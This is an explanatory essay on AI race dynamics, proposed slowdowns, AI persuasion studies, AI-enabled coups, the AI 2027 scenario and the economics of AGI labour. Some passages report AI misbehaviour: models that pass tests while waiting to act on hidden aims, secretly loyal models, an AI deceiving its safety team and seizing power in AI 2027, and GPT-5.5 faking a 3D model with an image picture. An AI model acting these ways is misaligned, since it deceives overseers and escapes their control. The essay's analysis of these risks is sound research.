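*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lays out three steps for the slowdown that Amodei called for in September. First, every leading lab would have independent evaluators inside it. Next, labs in democracies would agree to limit the pace of development. Finally, they would coordinate with China on measures ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support.

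Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by themselves by more than the American lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. With an eight-month lead, about what CAISI measured in the spring, American labs could work at half speed for 16 months before Chinese labs caught up, if the Chinese labs kept their current pace. With a four-month lead, they would have only eight months. They might have longer in practice, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and might slow down too. Amodei therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible through export controls on chips and measures against distillation.

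Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December that nobody says how large a lead is enough. Qian asked people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?" and got no clear answer, though the policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead was always better. Qian warns that unless someone sets a number, the need to get further ahead first could become a permanent excuse for not slowing down.

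Qian thinks people keep raising the target for the American lead because they fear China's other strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into comparable computing power. Some Chinese researchers have gone home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. A slowdown would do little to help China gain computing power or researchers. One could set a target by estimating how many months the safety work needs and how fast Chinese labs would close the gap, but the first estimate is very uncertain.

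Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead should cover and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The first reactions to the proposal were hostile, with the Chinese state newspaper Global Times calling it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

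The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It compares his plan to the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader pauses and the follower races. Taking chips from the follower makes it less likely to win the race, but does not make it want to pause. China would pause only if it worried more about losing control of AI or less about coming second.

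An agreement with China would also need a way to detect cheating. Amodei compares a speed limit on AI that improves itself to the American-Soviet SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. Each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, but satellite images cannot show how quickly the models in a data centre are improving themselves. In 1963, when the nuclear powers could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance, they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

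## Whether a company, a government or the AI itself would hold the advantage

The company that built the first superintelligence, the government of the country where the company operates, or the AI itself could hold the advantage. The company would have the technology first. The government has an army and can usually make companies obey. The AI would be more capable than either, and its builders might not be able to control it.

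### The company

A company that built superintelligence would start with the model's weights, the data centres that run it and the staff who understand it. It would also know before outsiders what the model could do. But it would have no soldiers, police or courts, and it would depend on chips from a few factories, planning permits and large amounts of electricity. If the company openly defied its government, officials could arrest its managers, cut off its power or seize its buildings long before its AI could produce any new weapons.

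The company might be able to capture the state without fighting it. It could spend its profits on lobbying, sell AI to ministries and armed forces until they could not work without it, and use the AI to persuade voters and officials. Elections and courts might carry on as before while the government passed whatever laws and signed whatever contracts the company wanted.

Companies already lobby governments, and armies depend on a few weapons makers, yet these firms do not rule the countries they supply, partly because a government can usually find another supplier. A government could also switch AI suppliers today, since the top American AI companies are only weeks apart in capability, but it could not do so if only one company had superintelligence.

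### How well AI persuades

Persuasion is the newest part of the argument, and researchers have tested it directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Participants then chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for the statement, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and in a separate test it was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

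The AI seems to have won by writing far more than the debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. An unscrupulous owner would therefore not need accurate claims to persuade people.

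Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

AI also persuades people far less in ordinary use than in an open debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because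 a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

A shift of 1 point could decide a close election, and a company that argued its case on many subjects for years might achieve more than this experiment did on one. But persuading a country to accept a company's rule would require a much larger shift.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 also showed how hard it is to get people to listen. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million text messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. If each text had gone to a different person and each conversation had moved its voter by 13 points, the average shift among recipients would have been about 0.15 points. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that advertisers spent over $187 million on AI-generated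 advertisements, mostly for Republicans, and that the Democrats won by a landslide. Nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the advertisements, though, and many were too absurd to believe.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were superhuman at persuasion outside experiments, its effects should already be visible, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He finds no evidence of such effects. This may be partly because rival campaigns have similar tools and cancel one another out, whereas a company with the only superintelligence would face no such opposition. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access, suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

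There is little sign so far of a company using its AI to capture the state. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts election questions just before the midterms. The chatbot recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When it had access to its memory of a user, its answers leaned very slightly towards that user's own party. A company trying to capture the state would more likely push everyone the same way, but comparing answers with and without memory would not detect a slant present in both.

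Disclosure could weaken such a campaign. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some participants beforehand that a chatbot would try to persuade them, and showed them its instructions. This reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect on all 60 political issues tested. A company trying to capture a government would have good reason not to disclose anything, so a disclosure rule would need enforcement.

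### Influence over officials

A company might gain more from influencing a few officials than from persuading millions of voters. Officials who use its AI to analyse policy consult it willingly and often, so the company does not have to compete for their attention.

Anthropic tested this kind of influence on 50 professional analysts, according to the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel. The analysts used an AI agent to judge whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. Each analyst made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, so without any influence the analysts would have agreed with it about half the time. They agreed with it 86 per cent of the time. When an analyst started with the opposite view, the agent changed it in 60 per cent of cases. About three-quarters of the analysts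 used the agent's arguments in their own explanations, but only 15 per cent acknowledged the agent.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it opposed expansion. The sample was small, and Anthropic had made the agents argue harder than they normally would. But the agents did not misrepresent any data, so a company could influence a ministry's decisions in this way without telling a lie that an auditor might find.

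### Why identical workers favour large organisations

AI workers could also let an organisation grow much larger before it became inefficient. Companies save money as they grow by spreading fixed costs, such as research, over more sales. But employees have their own interests, so a large company spends a lot on supervision, and its departments often work against one another. At some size, these costs outweigh the savings.

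Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that copies of one AI, all serving the same person, would avoid most of these costs. If a fifth of a company's staff supervised the rest, replacing them all with AI copies that needed no supervision would let the same number of workers produce a quarter more. The company could also keep expanding without assigning a growing share of its workers to supervision. Dai thought some countries might put their whole economy under one AGI and outcompete any country that refused.

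If this argument is right, a single winner is more likely, because the biggest organisation would gain the most from AI workers. But copies of an AI would still have to share information, and a central office might know less about local conditions than the firms it replaced. The copies would also share blind spots, so an error that one human employee makes once could appear in thousands of offices at the same time. Their shared aims would help the owner only if those were the aims the owner wanted them to have.

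### The government

Unlike the company, a government has armed forces, tax revenue and the legal power to give orders, but it usually lacks the model, the specialists who built it and the ability to act quickly. It may also not know what the company has. The US government, for example, learned of the cryptographic weaknesses only when OpenAI and Anthropic reported them.

A government could take control in several ways. It could nationalise the company and appoint its managers. It could leave the company private but compel it to let the state use its models, perhaps ahead of other customers. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president require firms to put defence orders first. A single national project would go furthest, by merging the staff, secrets and computing hardware of several companies.

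Merging the leading American companies into one project would remove its nearest competitors, though it would not immediately make their best model much better. The project's closest rival would then be Chinese, so its lead would be months instead of weeks. It would also have far more compute than any of the companies had alone. But without domestic competitors, nobody else in the United States would have a comparable AI with which to check the project.

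Company owners could challenge nationalisation in court, researchers could resign, and legislators could refuse to fund it. Other countries might see nationalisation as a bid for dominance and sabotage the project. If the project survived, the government could use its AI for surveillance and policing at home, where it already has authority, much sooner than it could overcome a nuclear-armed rival.

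### AI-enabled coups

A few people within a government might take the advantage for themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a small group seize power, whether its members are heads of state, military officers or company executives. Even dictators have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. The August 1991 coup in Moscow, for example, failed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. If AI did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could ignore such refusals.

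Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers, the first of which is a workforce of AIs openly loyal to an institution's leader. A president could replace reluctant civil servants with AIs that carry out any order. Citizens would also lose bargaining power if the state no longer needed their work.

The second is secret loyalty, where someone who helped train a model could make it serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. If armies and ministries then adopted the model, that person could take control of all of them at once. This is the most direct way for a company executive to make up for not having an army. The loyalty might also pass to later models, since earlier ones help build them.

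The third is exclusive access, where a few people might have sole use of an AI far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. A company that used its best model internally for months before releasing it could put its executives in this position, especially if progress were very fast.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against each danger. They say that developers and governments should train AI to refuse to help with coups, and that military systems should obey the law over any commander's orders. Outside experts should inspect models for hidden loyalties, and security should be strong enough to stop insiders from tampering. To prevent exclusive access, companies should tell outsiders what their systems can do and share access to the strongest abilities with several bodies that can check one another. Armed forces should buy from more than one supplier.

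Each of these safeguards has drawbacks. A military AI that judges whether an order is lawful might refuse a legitimate one in a crisis, and the leader's staff might be able to retrain it. Sharing a powerful model more widely gives more people the chance to misuse it. Inspectors may miss a hidden loyalty, since nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims from its weights.

Coups have often succeeded with only a small part of the armed forces, so a few automated units in the capital might be enough to seize power if everyone else hesitated. This is a possible answer to the objection that a leader would still need human soldiers until machines could replace them, and that a robot army would take years to build and be hard to hide.

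The plotters would also be taking a great risk. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the report observed that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, because they can't easily have other people monitor it at the same time. They might therefore hand power to the AI by accident. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a long podcast interview, examines the report in more detail.

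### The AI system

A builder that cannot control its AI gains nothing from being first, because the AI would use its research, weapons and factories for its own ends.

An AI would begin with great skill, many copies of itself and a place inside the company's own systems. It would have no legal rights and no property, including the hardware it ran on. For some time it would also need people to make chips and keep the power on. In its early days its owners could switch it off, and governments could order them to. Switching it off would become much harder once hospitals, armies and power grids depended on it.

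The argument for expecting a loss of control starts from how developers train AI. They reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, then test the model, rather than writing its aims into it directly. A model could behave well in tests because its aims are honest, because it wants to score well, or because it is waiting for a better opportunity. The difference might not matter until the AI was powerful enough to act on its real aims. If AI were by then quickly designing its successors, people would have little time to find the problem and might pass it on to every later model.

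There are several reasons to doubt that the AI itself would gain the advantage. High intelligence doesn't by itself make a system want power, and training might produce AI that does assigned tasks and has no long-term plans. Developers can correct faults over many generations of weaker models, and can use other AIs to help supervise the strongest one. A badly behaved AI might also reveal itself while people could still stop it. These arguments are more convincing if progress is gradual, and the one about supervision assumes that the AI supervisors would not share the faults of the system they supervise.

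Paul Christiano, who has long expected AI progress to be fairly gradual, said in November 2026 that there was a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194*. Christiano called for a pause until security and alignment (the work of giving AI the aims its builders intend) were much better.

People might also give power to an AI they trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that many people oppose such a handover but that strong forces would push towards it. A general who overruled an AI that was better at strategy would lose battles, and a firm that overruled an AI that was better at management would lose customers. Presidents and directors could keep their titles while the AI made every important decision. Whether that counts as AI dominance depends on whether they could still take back the power to decide.

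### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025, describes a company, two governments and an AI all competing for control. The company, a fictional American firm called OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, a much longer lead than any American company has over its closest competitor today. It concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. The Pentagon buys its services, but slow procurement delays their use.

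In the scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its best company is six months behind. Its government nationalises AI research in 2026 and brings almost half of the country's compute into one collective. That is still only about 6 per cent of the world's total, so the government also plans to steal OpenBrain's weights, and does so in early 2027.

Later that year, OpenBrain's newest AI is doing research far faster than the company's staff can follow, and the safety team finds signs that it is deceiving them. After the findings leak, the US government joins the company's executives on a committee to oversee the project. The scenario then has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the AI because China is close behind. The AI builds a successor that serves its own aims, wins the government's trust and eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee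 shuts the AI down, pools the compute of several American companies and builds a system it can understand and control. A handful of officials and executives then hold immense power.

The company does not keep the advantage in either ending. It needs the government's protection and loses its independence once officials understand what it has built. The AI wins only because people who fear a foreign rival choose to keep using it. This sequence is plausible, but the scenario is not evidence that it will happen. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the authors wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that each added detail makes a story less likely to be true as a whole.

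The authors have since revised their dates in both directions. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted. At that rate, AI would advance from fully automated programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026, newer data had raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

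Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than the three had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

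The largest change came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which would put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI good enough to replace all its human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

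This revision depends heavily on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and public test scores imply a much smaller acceleration. The chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, so either the model was badly wrong or the estimate is too high. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks shorter forecasts are justified but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

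Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, followed by an international agreement. They believe companies are not on track to control such AI. They also think that if a company trained it soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the finished model. A rival government would then have the technology almost as soon as the company did.

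## What AGI is worth as labour and why it would not be free

Whoever controlled an AGI would have a workforce as well as a possible weapon. A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, and the copies need no wages, sleep or holidays. But each copy needs chips and electricity for as long as it works, and customers will not pay its owner more than a rival would charge. The owner would therefore probably earn far less than the work is worth, and less than some writers expect when they describe AGI as free labour that would bring immense wealth.

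### The free-labour claim

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, describes "AGI labor" as AI agents and autonomous systems "operating at near-zero marginal cost", meaning that each extra hour of their work costs almost nothing to supply. Stiefenhofer expects this labour to push wages down by reducing what an extra hour of human work adds to output, and calls for a new social contract. The billions of artificial scientists and engineers in Aschenbrenner's essay would be a workforce of this kind.

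The blog post *What if AGI is Free?* (2025) considers the same idea from the customer's side. If AI put programmers out of work but "everyone with a laptop has access to free programmers", the builder would have no special advantage, because everyone else would have the same labour.

AI labour that cost nothing to supply would make its owner rich only if nobody else could offer it. If several companies sold it, they would undercut each other until the price was close to zero.

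### Two estimates of its value

The simplest estimate of AGI's worth as labour is the world's yearly wage bill, because that is what employers now pay for the work AGI would do. World output is about $120 trillion a year, and workers receive about half of it (the labour share), so the wage bill is about $60 trillion a year. The estimate would be smaller for an AI that could do only cognitive work.

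Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, gives a much larger estimate of $15 quadrillion, or $15,000 trillion, according to Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). He speaks of a "quadrillion dollar magnet" that draws companies towards AGI. His estimate is a present value, which is what a stream of future income is worth today. People prefer money now to money later, so economists reduce each future payment by a discount rate for each year of delay.

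*Benefits of AGI* gives the assumptions behind a similar figure of $13,500 trillion: world output rises tenfold, about as much as it grew between 1820 and 2010, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. At that rate, an income that continues forever is worth 20 times its yearly amount, so $13,500 trillion corresponds to an extra $675 trillion a year. A tenfold rise adds nine times the original output, so that output must have been $75 trillion. With a starting output of $120 trillion, the same method gives $21,600 trillion.

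The $13,500 trillion figure holds only if the whole increase arrives at once. If it came 20 years from now, the figure would fall to about $5,100 trillion. Doubling the discount rate to 10 per cent would halve the original figure.

Discounted at 5 per cent, a permanent wage bill of $60 trillion a year has a present value of $1,200 trillion, less than a tenth of Russell's figure. The wage bill covers only work that people already do, while his figure also includes everything else that a much richer world would produce.

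Neither number is a forecast of the owner's profit. Suppose a firm pays an accountant $1,000 for a report and an AI company offers the same report for $50. The firm saves $950, and the AI company receives $50, some of which it spends on computing. The wage-bill estimate would count the whole $1,000 as going to the AI company. Russell's figure measures the gain to the world, including customers, and does not show how that gain would be divided.

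### What an hour of AI work costs

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. Customers can pay twice as much per token to have the model work up to 2.5 times as fast.

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers suggest that an hour of an agent's work costs roughly $53. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Each researcher's agents did 5.7 workdays of work per day, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work as an agent's workday, so the $2,400 bought about 46 hours of work.

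The true figure may be higher, because the 5.7 workdays may be an average, and average spending was well above the median. A tenth of researchers spent about $23,000 a day or more, so even if everyone else spent as little as these figures allow, the average would be about $3,260 a day, or $71 an hour.

At $2,400 a day, a researcher's agents would cost $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less, because its prices to customers include a profit margin. But it also gives up revenue, because chips running agents for its researchers cannot also serve customers.

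An agent and a person may also get different amounts of work done in an hour, and OpenAI's agents finished only 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If an agent spent one hour on a three-hour task, each completed task would cost about $115, including failed attempts, or $38 per hour of human work. If it spent three hours, each would cost about $345, or $115 per hour of human work. Someone also has to check the results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

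The researchers were also willing to give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the agents, which provides another estimate. Taken literally, 60 researchers with agents do as much as 100 without them, so each researcher's agents add the work of two-thirds of a researcher. Since those agents cost $2,400 a day, the equivalent of one extra researcher costs $3,600 a day. This estimate is rough because it relies on opinions and because a smaller team would have more computing power per person.

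AI work can already cost as much as human work. In June 2026, The Decoder wrote that in some regions a heavy business user's monthly AI bill could pay for experienced developers (*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*). ITPro reports that Microsoft and a growing number of other companies are trying to curb their employees' use of AI because of its cost.

### Falling prices and rising bills

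The cost of a given piece of AI work is falling quickly. Epoch AI found that the price per token for the same level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. At that pace, work that costs $53 today would cost about $5 in two years.

Better software and better chips both lower the cost of running AI. In September 2026, The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported that OpenAI had cut the cost of serving its models by 20 per cent with help from one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol. Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI designed itself, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as the commercial systems in the same test.

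Total spending can rise while prices fall, because customers buy more work and move to more capable models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at twice the price of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI, valued at list prices, rose 62 per cent between September and October.

### What the owner could charge

Suppose a person charges $50 for an hour of bookkeeping, and an AI can do the same work for $5 in running costs. A company with the only such AI could charge $49 and keep $44. If a second company had an equally good AI with the same running cost, competition would push the price down close to $5, and most of the $45 saving would go to customers.

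The length of a lead affects the owner's income as well as its military power. If leads were as short as today's, rivals would soon sell similar work. Epoch AI takes falling token prices as a sign that the market is becoming more competitive. A company that kept a monopoly on AGI for years could charge much more.

Even a monopolist could not sell unlimited work at today's wages. A firm might pay $50 for an hour of bookkeeping it needs, but it would not pay $5,000 for 100 hours when one is enough. To sell the other 99 hours, the AI's owner would have to find less valuable uses for them and charge less. Multiplying the number of AI workers by today's wage therefore overstates what a huge AI workforce could earn.

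Tasks that AI cannot do would keep their value, and some might become more valuable. If the design for a $400,000 house costs $20,000, free designs would cut the price of the house by only 5 per cent. They might also lead more people to order houses, which would raise the pay of builders and the price of land.

If compute were the scarce input, much of the income would go to whoever owned the chips, the power stations and the sites for data centres. The builder of the best model might own few of these, so it could have a clear technical lead and still pay most of its revenue to its suppliers.

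### The wage ceiling

AI would limit what people could earn from any work that it could do equally well. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out this limit for an economy in which AGI can do every kind of valuable work. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, treats people and compute as perfect substitutes within each task, which means that one can always replace the other at a constant rate. In Restrepo's notation, the amount of work done on a task is

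X = L + Q/α

If it takes α units of compute to replace one unit of human work, and each unit of compute costs p, an employer will never pay a person more than αp for a unit of work, because compute could do the same work for that amount.

For example, if half an hour on a chip does the work of one hour of bookkeeping, and an hour on the chip costs $4, no bookkeeper can earn more than $2 an hour. If another task takes 50 hours on the chip for each hour of human work, the ceiling on wages would be $200 an hour. The ceiling can therefore differ greatly between two jobs, even if AI can do both.

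The ceiling also falls as AI gets cheaper. If using AI to replace an hour of human work costs $115, AI doesn't threaten a worker who earns $40 an hour. If the price fell tenfold, to $11.50, that worker would have to accept lower pay or find a different job.

Wages would not fall to zero, because compute has an opportunity cost, which is the value of its best alternative use. If an hour on a chip could earn $100 in medical research, nobody would rent it out for bookkeeping at $4. The price would rise to $100, and if the chip does two hours of a bookkeeper's work in that hour, the most a bookkeeper could charge would rise to $50 an hour. Strong demand for compute in other uses would therefore keep human wages higher.

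Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it can do without. As compute expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work but may leave some of the supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" because compute would be more useful elsewhere, for instance in reducing threats to human survival.

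Workers' share of income still falls towards zero in Restrepo's model. If total wages stayed at $60 trillion a year while world output rose tenfold to $1,200 trillion, that share would drop from 50 to 5 per cent. In the model itself, the average wage ends up higher than before AGI, but nearly all the growth goes to the owners of compute.

### Whether wages could fall below the cost of living

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a more pessimistic argument. Production needs some things, such as land, that investment cannot quickly increase. If AI adds a vast number of workers while the amount of land stays the same, each extra worker contributes less, and wages could fall below the cost of keeping a person alive.

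Suppose labour and land contribute equally to output, and AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100. Output then rises only tenfold, so pay for an hour of work falls to a tenth of its former level. Better technology could offset this fall by getting more out of the same land.

Restrepo's model leaves out any such fixed input, so doubling all the work doubles output. This omission is probably the main reason for the disagreement. If supplies of energy, minerals and land can easily be expanded or used more efficiently, wages could hold up even with an enormous artificial workforce. If not, the ceiling on wages could fall below the price of food, and people without other income would need help from the state or the owners of the scarce resources.

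*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change on the way to full automation. In the model, tasks differ in complexity, and AI automates the simpler ones first. Wages rise at first, because the economy becomes more productive and people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. Later, wages fall as more displaced workers compete for fewer tasks.

What happens to output and wages depends on how many very complex tasks there are. If there are always enough of these tasks that AI cannot yet do, output and wages can both keep rising, at roughly the pace of the past century in rich countries. If there are few, wages eventually collapse. In the "aggressive" scenario, AI can do every task within five years, and wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation.

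Wages also depend on investment. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and capital accumulation, which raises them by giving people more and better equipment for their remaining tasks. If automation moves too fast, wages can fall even though AI never learns to do everything. Korinek and Suh calculate that slower automation could benefit workers considerably, but the economy would lose a growing share of the output that faster automation would have brought.

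Restrepo's higher average wage is compatible with a collapse of this kind, because it is a long-run result from which we can infer little about the years of adjustment. The average can also rise while people whose scarce skills AI makes abundant suffer large losses.

### How much paid work AI can do now

These models assume that AI can do all work or will soon be able to. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides one measure of how close today's AI has come. It tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of their past work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average was 28.9 hours and $633, or about $22 an hour.

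An AI agent receives the client's brief and any accompanying files, and has to deliver the finished work. Three human judges compare each result with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. These were mostly cheaper ones, and made up only 1.2 per cent of the projects' total value. Agents often produced corrupt files or unfinished work, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's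 GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21 per cent.

Some of the increase came from giving the agents more resources. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the original spending limit as $30 a project. The limit in the July tests was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised their drafts.

The last column of the table divides the spending limit by the success rate to show how much a successful project could cost, including the money spent on failures. Actual costs were lower whenever an agent finished without reaching its limit.

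| Model | Success rate | Spending limit per project | Highest possible cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |
| Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |

A client who tried Fable 5 first, and hired a freelancer whenever it failed, could pay up to $683 a project on average, compared with $633 for freelancers alone. With Fable 5.2's success rate and the same $150 limit, the figure would be about $522, roughly a sixth less than for freelancers alone. This assumes that the AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, which was not true of Manus.

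The client would also need a person to check the work. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in three dimensions, but it used an image generator to fake a picture of one. Checking takes much less time than doing the work, though. In the original study, human judges needed about 11 minutes for each comparison.

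How long a project takes a person was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, but they still struggle to transcribe music or to test a video game by playing it. AI could therefore cap some freelancers' wages at a low level while not yet threatening the pay of others on the same website.

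The test leaves out tutoring, project management and other work with clients or colleagues, so even a score of 100 per cent would not show that an AI could do every remote job. It also leaves out physical work. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo Sim, a test of controlling simulated robots, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. But physical work also takes a real robot, which someone has to build, power and repair, so adding a worker would take more than copying the software.

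## How much faster an economy of artificial workers could grow

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. If AI could do all the work that people do, growth might exceed 30 per cent a year, because the economy could produce its own workers. Many economists expect much slower growth, at least for a few decades, because the tasks that AI cannot do would limit how fast the rest of the economy could grow.

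### Labour that money can build

Economists use a production function to calculate output from the labour, machines and other inputs that go into it. A common one is

Y = T × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, T is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, and K is capital, such as machines and buildings. Doubling both L and K doubles output.

If the number of workers is fixed, each addition of capital raises output by less than the one before. Ten times as much capital only doubles output, and 100 times as much only quadruples it, because there is nobody to operate most of the new machines. Investment alone cannot sustain growth for long, so lasting growth in income per person has to come from better technology.

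An economy that can build workers as well as machines can have ten times as many of both and produce ten times as much. That output pays for ten times as many new workers and machines as before, so growth does not slow down. The growth rate depends on what each worker costs and how much of the output people invest.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when growth in such an economy would be "explosive", meaning more than 30 per cent a year. It would be if an artificial worker cost less than

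$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people invest. If s is 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware able to match one person would cost about that much at 2023 prices, assuming that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs ten times as many, each worker would cost $150,000, and growth in the model would be only about 6 per cent a year even if nothing ever wore out. Hardware prices were halving every two and a half years, so it would take about eight years to make up the difference.

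Today's AI workers cost more than $15,000. At OpenAI's prices for customers, 2,000 hours of its agents' work costs about $106,000. An employer would pay that every year, whereas the $15,000 buys hardware that lasts several years. Neither figure includes a robot for physical work.

### The case for explosive growth

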